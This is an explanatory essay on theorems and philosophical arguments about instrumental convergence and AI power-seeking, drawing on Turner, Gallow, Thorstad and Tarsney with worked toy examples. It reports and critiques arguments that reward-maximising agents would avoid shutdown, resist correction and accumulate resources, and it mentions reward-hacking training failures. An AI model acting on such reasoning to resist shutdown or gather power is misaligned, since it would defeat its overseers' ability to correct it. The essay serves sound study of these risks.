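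Suppose the lake, the mine and the two kinds of works have rewards of 20, 19, 16 and 0 in some order, leaving aside the starting state, whose reward the agent gets either way. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first day carries half of the weight, so the agent prefers the mine when the average of the mine's reward and the better works' reward exceeds the lake's reward. Of the 24 possible orders, 14 favour the lake and 10 favour the mine. With a discount factor of 0.99, the day in the mine hardly matters, and 16 orders favour the mine. So if the agent is impatient, most orders can favour the option with fewer final outcomes.

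Turner and colleagues' other main theorem removes the problem of timing by considering agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited period. For such an agent, only the share of time it eventually spends in each state matters. This long-run outcome might be staying in one state forever or going around a cycle. If one set of outcomes includes a renamed copy of another, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set, provided that these outcomes share no states with any other outcome that could be best. The lake and the two kinds of works satisfy these conditions, and the count is 16 to 8.

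Because this theorem ignores the route, it applies to many more environments, but it doesn't show what the agent does along the way. Turner and colleagues prove that if an action strictly increases POWER for an agent that maximises average reward, the action also strictly increases POWER at discount factors close enough to 1. They leave for future work the corresponding claim about which actions are optimal.

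Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so the same tendencies can appear without an exact symmetry. Suppose that going right in the Pac-Man example carries a 10% chance of death, whichever fruit the agent tries to get. No swap turns certain death into a 90% chance of an apple and a 10% chance of death, so the exact symmetry no longer holds. But an agent prefers that gamble to certain death exactly when it prefers an apple to death, so four of the six assignments still favour going right. Other kinds of randomness could change that number, and Turner and colleagues leave almost symmetrical environments to further work.

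### Why most agents would avoid shutdown

Turner and colleagues show that if an agent could settle permanently in at least two states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. This holds both for ordinary states and for terminal states, which the agent can never leave, like death in Pac-Man. A robot that could stop forever at any spot in a room will probably not choose the exact centre, though it might cross it on the way to another spot.

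An agent can't leave a terminal state, so if it prefers to end up elsewhere, it has to avoid that state. In one small environment from the 2021 paper, the agent can settle in any of four states, one of which is terminal. Turner and Tadepalli show that at least three-quarters of the reward functions in every orbit make it optimal to avoid the terminal one. They suggest that in the full Pac-Man game, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

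The argument relies on death being one outcome among many, and doesn't assume that agents fear death or that death has a low utility. The same argument applies to shutdown if shutdown is a terminal state, and Turner and colleagues infer that agents that maximise average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet have a formal account of when seeking POWER takes power from other agents.

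In his thesis, Turner goes further and argues that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" because most possible goals conflict with human ones. Inferring a probability from a proportion of goals is valid only if the goals in each orbit are about equally likely. In the Pac-Man example, four of the six assignments favour going right, but an observer with reason to think there was a 90% chance that death was worth 10 to the agent should expect it to go left. Turner and colleagues accept that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, since designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions what such results imply about the risk from AI.

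### Agents that do not maximise

Unlike real agents, optimal agents know everything about their environment. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of lottery ticket would make you rich, but it would be strange to say you have the power to win the lottery. They describe a fork in an environment with an enormous number of actions. Going left gives a choice of two outcomes, and half of the available actions lead to each. Going right gives a choice of three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to the third.

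With uniform random rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of ½ at the fork. Once it has discovered everything except the two rare actions, it can choose the best of three outcomes, and its POWER rises to ¾. An agent that knows every action can choose the best of five, so its POWER is ⅚. The partly informed agent gains more power by going left, where it knows how to reach two outcomes, while the fully informed one gains more by going right. Agents that differ only in knowledge can therefore disagree about which state offers more power.

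Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They consider any decision rule that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. A rule is retargetable from left to right if a particular swap turns every setting that makes left more likely into one that makes right more likely. If n swaps do this, and different swaps never produce the same new setting, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour right as favour left. The proof uses the earlier pairing argument. Each setting that favours left has n partners that favour right, and no other setting shares them.

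They apply four decision rules to the six assignments. A maximiser picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimiser picks the one with the lowest. A Boltzmann chooser picks outcome x with probability proportional to e^u(x), so it usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, which here means worth at least 3. The last four columns of the table show each rule's probability of picking a fruit.

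| Death | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser each favour fruit in four of the six assignments. The minimiser chooses death only when death has the lowest utility, which is as rare as death having the highest. Turner and Tadepalli claim in their caption that all four rules strictly favour fruit in two-thirds of the assignments, but their own figures show that the satisficer does so in only two of the six. In the other four, death and one fruit are both good enough, so the satisficer is equally likely to choose either. The theorem still holds, because no assignment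 makes the satisficer more likely to choose death than fruit. But an easily satisfied agent has a much weaker tendency to survive than the two-thirds figure suggests.

The result extends to every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Examples are drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them, and quantilising, which means picking at random from some top fraction of the options. The result can also apply to a rule that has no utility function. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that chooses death whatever its setting, because that agent isn't retargetable.

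An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and then steers towards it gets a fruit two-thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of a driver to explain how this differs from moving at random. Driving to a randomly chosen destination takes as much skill as driving to any other, but turning the wheel at random soon ends in a crash.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple, shows what happens when an agent lacks that skill. The player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets, and the first room contains only a key. Turner and Tadepalli prove that for agents that maximise the value of their items, at least three times as many rearrangements of positive item values favour leaving the first room as favour staying. But DQN, an algorithm that learns Atari games by trial and error, scored zero in published tests, so it never picked up even the first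 key. Changing the items' values would not affect its training, because it would never receive the rewards. Two DQN agents with different item values would therefore treat the temple in the same way, but not because of instrumental convergence.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will usually be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train agents for many tasks. If so, more capable agents would bring about a greater variety of final outcomes and would also tend more strongly to seek the power needed to reach them.

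An agent's values matter as much as how it decides. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Turner and Tadepalli consider a version in which every move except down is fatal. If agents value final outcomes, most will climb down, because that keeps more outcomes available. If they instead value the first move for its own sake, with a different reward for each of the five moves, four-fifths of the possible assignments favour a fatal move. The theorems' conclusion that most agents stay alive therefore applies only to agents that value final outcomes.

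The theorems also don't show that training an agent with a reward function makes it want that reward. In a note added in 2023 to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems want what people want. He said it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training. This weakens the case for using the theorems to predict how trained systems will behave, but doesn't affect their use in the valleys, where the agents' values are the reward function by definition.

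### What the theorems leave open about particular pairs

Even if most reward functions favour an action, two given agents may not both take it. In the Pac-Man example, four of the six assignments favour going right, but in eight of the 15 possible pairs of assignments, one agent goes left and the other goes right. In four pairs, both agents go right but then choose different fruits. In the remaining three, both agents want the same outcome most and behave identically throughout.

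How strongly two agents disagree also doesn't determine whether they make the same first move. If one agent gives the apple 10, death 5 and the cherry 0, and another has the opposite values, with the apple at 0, death at 5 and the cherry at 10, both go right, because each can get a fruit it likes better than death. But if one agent gives death 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0, and another gives death 5, the apple 10 and the cherry 0, the first chooses death and the second goes right. The values of this second pair are much more similar, but the two agents disagree about whether death is the best outcome, and only that matters for the first move.

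The theorems are useful when we don't know what the agents want. When we do know, we can work out their best actions directly. For example, the paperclip and staple agents both have no use for a lake, so we can predict that both will open the mine. Now suppose two agents each assign a different utility to death and to each of n fruits, independently and with every assignment equally likely. They make the same first move with probability (n² + 1)/(n + 1)² and end up with the same outcome with probability 1/(n + 1). With two fruits, these probabilities are 5/9 and 1/3. With ninety-nine fruits, the agents make the same first move about 98% of the time but reach the same outcome only 1% of the time.

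## The case that different values lead to different choices

Agents that want different fruit in the Pac-Man example mostly make the same first move, because they care only about where they end up. In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Gallow lets agents also care about the move itself. He finds far less agreement, though he finds that random values favour three kinds of choice.

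### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

Gallow objects to Bostrom's inference from what is useful to an agent to what the agent will pursue, because pursuing something useful can mean giving up something the agent values more. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has a reason not to stockpile resources or invent new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

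Some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively with no downside, every agent can use it. An ability to dance the Macarena with no downside is useful in the same trivial sense, but nobody expects advanced machines to learn the dance for that reason. If power instead means having more options, it can be a burden, because more options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what counts as promoting a goal, including whether making the goal more likely to be achieved is enough.

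Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire money and technology with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes there are few is assuming something about the agent's values. This is only partly right, because some drawbacks also depend on the agent's skill. If an agent could build a furnace in a second, it would hardly mind the delay, even if it were in a hurry. But an agent that objects to felling trees would still object however skilled it was.

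### Small worlds and grand worlds

In Gallow's model, a "world" is one way everything could turn out. If worlds record only how many clips the valley holds at the end of the year, mining the north seam and mining the south seam can lead to the same world. If worlds also record which seam the agent mined, the two acts always lead to different worlds, and an agent may prefer mining the north seam for its own sake. Gallow calls a decision small-world if two available acts could lead to the same world, and grand-world if they never could.

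Gallow points out that Turner and colleagues, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, start from small worlds, but he argues that real agents face grand-world decisions. Suppose an agent most wants to calculate digits of π, and could pause to turn human bodies into something more useful to it. A model that excluded preferences about how the agent spends its time could not represent an agent that would rather keep calculating.

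His Proposition 1, that infinitely many desires favour each of two acts with different expected consequences, holds for both kinds of decision. If acts A and B differ in this way, some set of worlds is more likely under A than under B. For an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to every world in that set and 0 to every other world, A has the higher expected utility. The same is true for any two utilities, as long as the worlds in the set get the higher one, so infinitely many desires favour A. Exchanging A and B shows that infinitely many desires also favour B.

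According to Proposition 2, for any act in a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make that act better than every alternative. The proof assigns a utility of 1 to every world in which the agent chooses the act and 0 to all others, so the act has an expected utility of 1 and its alternatives have 0.

Suppose an agent can pick any of three prizes or draw one at random from a hat. If it cares only about the prize, drawing can't be better than picking its favorite, because the expected utility of the draw is an average of the three prizes' utilities. But an agent that enjoys surprises might prefer drawing from the hat to picking any of the prizes.

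### How random values divide

Gallow then asks which act to expect from an agent whose values we don't know. He assumes that every world has the same expected utility, μ, and that a world's utility is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by the same amount. He also assumes that knowing how much the agent values one world doesn't help us predict how much it values another.

Proposition 3 is that such values are equally likely to favour act A over act B as B over A. Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but a simpler argument gives the idea. Each set of values has a reflection around μ, in which a world worth μ + 5 in the original is worth μ − 5. Both sets are equally likely, and if one favours A, the other favours B. The proposition holds in small worlds as well as grand ones.

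With three or more acts, this doesn't make every act equally likely to be the best. Proposition 5 says that in a grand-world decision with n acts, each act is best with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. Suppose the acts are A, B and C. A beats B half the time and C half the time, so if these results were independent, A would beat both a quarter of the time. But when A beats B, A's expected utility is probably high, which makes A more likely to beat C too. The chance that A beats both is therefore at least a quarter.

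Proposition 3 also implies that no act can be best more than half the time, because the best act must beat any given rival. Two agents with independent random values who face the same three acts therefore choose the same act between a third and 37.5% of the time. In the Pac-Man example with ninety-nine fruits, the agents made the same first move about 98% of the time.

### Leaving less to chance

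Proposition 4 describes a bias that remains even when values are random. Gallow now assumes that the utilities of all worlds come from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The probability that act A is best then rises with

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ_W P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to world W. This quantity is 1 if the agent knows exactly what A will lead to, and it falls as A spreads its probability over more worlds. The table compares three acts whose possible results are equally likely.

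| Act | Possible worlds | ‖P‖ | Probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 38% |
| B | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

The percentages match an illustration of Gallow's. Act C's expected utility is an average of four random numbers, so it is usually close to the mean, μ. Act A's is a single random number, so it is more often very high or very low. A very low value makes little difference to how often the agent chooses A, since the agent wouldn't have chosen it anyway, but a very high value makes A the best act.

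Gallow sees no general reason why gathering resources or improving technology should leave less to chance. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may be unable to predict its later choices, which would be a reason not to do it. A reader suggested that a world with fewer agents is more predictable. Gallow replied that a plan to get rid of people may itself leave a great deal to chance, because it depends on how they respond.

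He also stresses that a bias toward an act means only that the agent chooses it with a probability above 1/N when it has N options. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to pick either.

### Keeping one's desires

Gallow agrees with Bostrom that agents will often tend to keep their desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between outcomes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about the outcome, it gains nothing by changing its desires. If it prefers a, it gets a either way, and if it prefers b, it gets b only by keeping its present desires.

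In a grand world, the agent may also care about whether its desires change. It then compares the world in which it changes its desires and gets a with the better of two worlds in which it keeps them and gets a or b. If the three utilities come from the same distribution, then two-thirds of the time the best world is one in which it keeps its desires.

The bias depends on the decision, and Gallow gives an example in which it reverses. An agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. The agent serves its present goal by letting each press change what it wants.

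In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue against the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation assumes that the agent ranks possible futures by the desires it has when it chooses. On that assumption, changing its desires can be the worse choice at that moment, even if the agent has no complaint afterwards.

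### Take or Wait

The third bias is towards having more choices later, which Gallow illustrates with a game called Take or Wait. An agent sees a new prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far, so it has ten plans, one for each prize. If a world consists of the agent's choices and its prize, every plan leads to a single known world, so each plan is best with probability 1/10. Nine of the ten plans begin by waiting, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

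The bias weakens as the prizes run out. An agent still waiting on the ninth day is equally likely to prefer either of the two remaining prizes. Two agents with independent random values make the same first move 82% of the time but end up with the same prize only 10% of the time. The 82% is the sum of the probability that both wait (0.81) and the probability that both take the first prize (0.01). The Pac-Man example with nine fruits gives the same probabilities, so here Gallow's model agrees with the theorems of Turner and colleagues.

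Gallow shows that this bias doesn't depend on how the agent plans. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and uses that prediction to choose what to do now. Both usually wait, but in another of Gallow's examples they act differently even though both want only paperclips.

In that example, an infallible predictor has already given the agent 100 clips if he expects it to hand one back later, and nothing otherwise. Before deciding whether to hand one back, the agent can give up 90 clips to avoid hearing the prediction. Gallow's agent treats its own choices as evidence of what the predictor expects. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the clip, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100. Once it has heard the prediction, it will keep the clip. A sophisticated agent foresees this,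 gives up 90 clips to avoid hearing the prediction, hands over one more and ends up with 9. A resolute agent refuses to give up the 90, hands over one clip as planned and ends up with 99. A fair value swap therefore has to keep the agent's way of planning fixed, as well as its discount factor.

### Why more choices need not mean survival

Gallow uses Russian roulette to separate a bias towards more choices from a bias towards staying alive. An agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. If the game allows at most five rounds, the agent has six plans, from playing no rounds to playing all five, and five of them begin with playing a round.

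If the agent were equally likely to adopt any of the six plans, it would survive only about two-thirds of the time, although it could have guaranteed its survival. If its values were normally distributed, it would play the first round with a probability somewhat below five-sixths, because longer games depend more on chance, but still above one-half.

The safe option keeps the agent alive but gives it nothing more to decide. In the Pac-Man example, staying alive was the only way to get more choices, so a bias towards choices was also a bias towards survival. Here the agent gets more choices by risking its life.

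Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in the claim about power, but it may be of limited use for prediction.

### Single plans and shared first steps

In 2023, Gallow posted a draft of the paper on LessWrong, where one reader objected to his use of Proposition 3 because it compares two complete plans, while instrumental convergence is about early steps that many plans share. The reader imagined an agent in a world described by a thousand numbers. The agent can repeatedly make small changes to the world, or it can first improve its technology and then make changes ten times as large. Given any two plans, each might be equally likely to be the better one, yet almost every agent's best plan might still begin with improving its technology.

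For example, an agent might have ten days to change the water level of a pond. It can raise or lower the level by one centimetre a day by hand, or it can spend the first day building a sluice and then move the level up or down by ten centimetres a day for the other nine. Half of all agents want the water as high as possible, and half want it as low as possible.

An agent can raise the water 10 centimetres by hand, or build a sluice and use it to raise the water 90 centimetres. Agents that want high water prefer the sluice plan, while agents that want low water prefer the work by hand because it raises the water less. The agents divide equally between these two plans, as Proposition 3 predicts. But agents that want low water would adopt neither, because their best plan is to build the sluice and use it to lower the water. Every agent therefore begins by building the sluice, so Proposition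 3 doesn't rule out convergence on a first step.

Gallow replied that two opposing biases apply in such cases. If an early step leads to more choices, more plans begin with it, which makes the step more likely. But those plans may leave more to chance, which makes the step less likely. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

Agents are more likely to choose a direction that offers more plans, but uncertainty about the results can outweigh this. If going downstream offers two plans with certain results and going upstream offers three, an agent with random values goes upstream three-fifths of the time. If each upstream plan is instead a gamble among so many equally likely worlds that its expected utility is almost exactly the mean, μ, the agent goes upstream only when both downstream results are worth less than μ, which happens a quarter of the time.

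The reader then proposed removing both biases by making every result certain and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. Under Gallow's assumptions, the improvement would have no advantage over any other first action, because the same number of plans would begin with each. The improvement would help only if the agent's values followed a pattern that made larger changes worth more to it than smaller ones.

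Several readers thought that real values do follow such patterns, and objected to Gallow's assumption that you can't infer anything about a world's utility from the utility of similar worlds. Proposition 3 doesn't need that assumption, since reflecting all the values around μ works for any symmetric distribution, but Proposition 5 does. For example, an agent that wants the water as high or as low as possible will never choose to leave the pond alone if it can move the level either way, so the probability that leaving it alone is best is zero instead of at least 25%.

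Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural way to represent ignorance of an agent's desires, and asked his critics what they would use instead. One reader thought the only non-arbitrary distribution over an AI's goals is the one that actual training produces. Using that distribution might give better predictions, but it would require evidence about particular agents. Gallow also recommends using such evidence at the end of his paper.

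### How far an agent will go

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Gallow's distinction between what is useful to agents and what they pursue, and adds that agents may pursue the same thing to very different extents. He wants money and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also observe that a state may seek power without wiping out its rivals, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other states.

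Both agents might mine ore in the valleys, but if the staple agent also cared about the trout, it would stop before it polluted the stream. The two valleys could then look very different even though both agents had used the same means.

Thorstad disputes the argument that AI systems will seek power over people. He argues that it requires a very strong form of convergence, in which many agents would pursue something like power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. One informal defence starts by predicting that people will deploy AI systems with undesirable goals. Thorstad replies that a system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would have an undesirable goal but no obvious reason to seize control. The argument works only if agents give far too little weight to human disempowerment or have some other goal that could outweigh it.

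Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One agent, trained to leave as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he doubts that such failures would become catastrophic in more capable systems, because those systems understand instructions better. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave moral reasons.

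This is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because a model that can act may not behave the way its answers suggest. An agent can also understand a moral reason without being moved by it, if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right. Thorstad is more convincing in saying that the informal argument gives too little reason to expect such bad goals.

He also denies that the theorems of Turner and colleagues fill the gap. Shutdown avoidance explains why people couldn't simply turn off an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to. POWER in Turner's sense doesn't imply control over anyone either, since an agent might want it in order to save whales.

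A second objection is based on a thought experiment in which designers replace an agent's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states where the agent does only harmless things, like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

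One could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between kinds of sheep-counting and would value all of Dreamland about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the state-counting method that made shutdown look unattractive. The same problem arose when each of ten possible moments for Pac-Man's death counted as a separate outcome.

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements favour a crime. But he isn't law-abiding by luck, because his values were shaped by his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning rather than assigned at random. The objection applies equally to Gallow's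 random desires.

### Values over complete histories

Gallow's worlds include the whole of history, so his agents can value any sequence of actions for its own sake. This makes every pattern of behavior rational for some agent. If an agent twitches at random for a year, we can assign a utility of 1 to the history with exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. The agent has then done the best it could. Critics conclude that such utility functions are a poor model of agents with simple goals, so if agents with these functions don't converge, we may learn little from that about agents that want something like paperclips.

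Suppose a simple agent flips a coin each morning to decide whether to mine the north seam or the south. To describe it as maximizing a utility function over histories, we would have to specify the seam for every day, so the function would get longer each day even though the agent becomes no more complicated. A function that counts paperclips stays the same length however long the agent works. Random behavior can sometimes serve a simple goal, as when a rock-paper-scissors player chooses randomly so that a good opponent can't predict the next throw, but the miner's coin flips serve no further goal.

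Rewards for states have more structure than arbitrary values over histories. An agent that earns a reward every time it is in a certain state has a reason to return to that state or stay there, and therefore to protect its ability to do so. This is one reason to expect agents with reward functions to converge more than agents with utilities over histories. Giving simple utility functions more weight than complicated ones might also restore some convergence.

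But simple values can also concern the route an agent takes to the final state. "Never fell a tree" is at least as simple as "make as many paperclips as possible", and an agent that valued not felling trees above all else would leave the forest standing even if felling it would bring more resources. The agent that fetches milk has a simple goal too, and its preference for speed is about the route. Ruling out contrived utility functions therefore doesn't justify ignoring everything except the final state.

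The pond example shows how much the result depends on how outcomes are described. The agent again has ten days, and must raise or lower the water on each day that it isn't building the sluice. The table gives the share of agents for which building the sluice is the best first step, under three assumptions about what they value.

| What the agents value | Sluice is best | Work by hand is best | Either is equally good |
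|---|---|---|---|
| As high or as low a final level as possible | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each final level, with unrelated random utilities | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| Each complete history, with unrelated random utilities | 33% | 67% | 0% |

The agent can reach 11 final levels by hand and 10 with the sluice. Two levels can be reached either way, so there are 19 different levels, and 8 of them require the sluice while 9 require work by hand. If each level has an independent random utility, building the sluice is the only best choice for 8 agents in 19. The agent has 1,024 possible histories of raising and lowering the level by hand but only 512 with the sluice, because building it takes a day. If each history has an independent random utility instead, only a third of agents build the sluice.

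The physical facts are the same in every row. In the top row, the sluice is useful because it lets agents go further in whichever direction they prefer. In the second row, going further is no better on average, so the choice depends on how many levels each method can reach. In the bottom row, spending a day building halves the number of histories the agent can choose from.

So even if Gallow's critics persuade him to ignore the route, they still have to show that the agents' values are orderly enough for the sluice to help. His defenders have to explain why an agent would value each history independently of others almost exactly like it. The top row is the closest match for agents that want as many paperclips or staples as possible. If we know nothing about an agent, we can't choose a row without already assuming much of what is in dispute.

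## When power can be ranked without knowing an agent's values

In the pond example, the appeal of the sluice depended on how values were distributed among the agents. Tarsney asks how much we can predict if we assume very little about that distribution. He defines power by the range of results an agent could bring about, and proves that in some decisions nearly every agent would choose more power over less. In others, we can't say which choice is more likely without knowing something about the agent's values.

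### Trees, lotteries and a triangle

Tarsney represents a decision as a tree. At some points the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. Suppose the steel in a valley will end up as clips, staples or nails. The agent chooses a workshop, then a press, which may malfunction and make the wrong product. Everything that can happen after the agent chooses a particular workshop forms a subtree.

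A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy leads to a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as 50% clips, 25% staples and 25% nails. A subtree gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from. The agent values the subtree at the expected utility of the best lottery in that set, regardless of how it reached the subtree.

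With three outcomes, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. The corners are the lotteries that give clips, staples or nails for certain, and the centre gives each product a one-in-three chance. Points on the edge between clips and staples are lotteries with no chance of nails. A subtree's lotteries form a shape without dents, because the agent can randomise between any two strategies and so reach every point on the line between their lotteries.

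An agent's values set a direction in the triangle, and the agent picks the point in the shape that lies furthest in that direction. An agent that wants only clips picks the point furthest from the edge where clips are impossible, while one that dislikes only nails picks the point closest to the edge where nails are impossible.

This setting is more general than those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares or Turner and colleagues, because it requires neither separate regions nor discounted rewards, but it does assume that agents maximise expected utility. Tarsney treats this as the standard account of instrumental rationality, but he is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent would maximise expected utility.

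### Three grades of convergence

A random agent, in Tarsney's sense, has a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how likely they are, which is the same symmetry that Turner and colleagues used to define orbits. Second, every region of the space of possible utility functions has a nonzero probability. Third, the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

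Suppose a random agent must choose between two subtrees, one ranked above the other, and chooses at random if it is indifferent. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher subtree as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher subtree, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher subtree with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

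Only absolute convergence implies that two agents with different values will take the same branch. Under strict convergence, each agent might take the higher branch with a probability of just 51%, and two agents with independently drawn values would then make the same choice only 50.02% of the time. Even under absolute convergence, the agents can choose different lotteries once they are inside the same subtree.

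### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney defines four senses in which one subtree lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries than another.

| Relation | When subtree X gives more power than subtree Y | Strongest grade reached |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery in Y and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | All of Y's lotteries lie inside X's set, none of them on its boundary | Absolute |
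| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes in Y | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes in Y | Strict |

For an example of inclusion, suppose a workshop by the mill has a clip press that never fails, and a workshop by the river has an identical clip press and an equally reliable staple press. An agent that prefers staples to clips goes to the river. An agent that prefers clips can make them at either workshop, so it picks one at random with equal odds. Leaving aside agents that like the two products equally, three-quarters of random agents go to the river.

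The general proof has the same structure. No agent strictly prefers the smaller set, because its favorite lottery there is also in the larger one. But some possible agent would prefer any given lottery found only in the larger set to everything in the smaller set, because the smaller set is convex. Agents with slightly different values would too, so a randomly drawn agent has a positive probability of strictly preferring the larger set. The other agents are indifferent, and half of them choose the larger set.

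Interiority requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose an old workshop can make three products. It makes the one the agent asks for with probability 0.5 and each of the other two with probability 0.25. In a new workshop, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. The old workshop's lotteries form a small triangle strictly inside the new one's. Unless an agent likes all three products equally, the new workshop offers a lottery that improves on the agent's favorite from the old one by moving a little probability from a product it likes less to one it likes more. Every such agent therefore chooses the new workshop.

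Real choices rarely satisfy either relation, because most actions close off something that another would have left open. Tarsney therefore relaxes both relations. He argues that if we want to predict what agents will do without knowing their goals, an agent's power shouldn't depend on which particular outcomes it controls. In the Pac-Man example, going right doesn't include the option of certain death, but if we swap the labels of death and the apple, going right includes everything that going left offers. Permuted inclusion allows this swap, so it ranks going right higher.

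An agent is at least as likely to choose the subtree that ranks higher under this relation, because the distribution of values treats all labels alike and extra lotteries can't make a set worse. But the agent may not be strictly more likely to choose it, as in Tarsney's counterexample, where the upper branch has one lottery and the lower branch has two.

| Lottery | Clips | Staples | Nails |
|---|---|---|---|
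| Upper branch | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Lower branch, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Lower branch, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of clips and staples, the upper lottery becomes the first option on the lower branch. The lower branch also has an extra option, so it has more power. The chance of nails is the same under every option, so an agent that prefers clips goes up and one that prefers staples goes down. Agents with random preferences split equally between the branches. The extra option benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

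Permuted interiority avoids this by requiring some room to adjust the probabilities in every direction. Suppose one workshop offers a single lottery of 60% clips, 20% staples and 20% nails. Another offers 20% clips, 60% staples and 20% nails, but also lets the agent raise the chance of any one product by two percentage points and lower each of the others by one. Agents that clearly prefer clips choose the fixed lottery, so not all agents make the same choice. But an agent that values clips at 1, staples at 0.98 and nails at 0 chooses the adjustable workshop, even though it slightly prefers clips. It gets about 0.798 there by reducing the chance of nails, compared with 0.796 from the fixed lottery. Because of agents like this one, slightly more than half of random agents choose the adjustable workshop.

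### Are the results trivial?

Tarsney's relations don't refer to the agent's ends, unlike the definition that Gallow criticised for making power trivially useful. But Tarsney admits that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary. He thinks they still matter, partly because they show that agents will accept a risk to gain power.

Suppose the road to the new workshop is dangerous, and an accident would leave the valley with the agent's least favorite product. An agent that wants only clips expects 0.5 from the old workshop and 0.8 from the new one, so it takes the road if the chance of an accident is below 37.5%. An agent that dislikes only nails expects 0.75 and 0.9, so it takes the road only if the chance is below about 16.7%. At a 25% chance, the first agent would take the road and the second would not, although any agent with a preference among the products would accept some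 risk.

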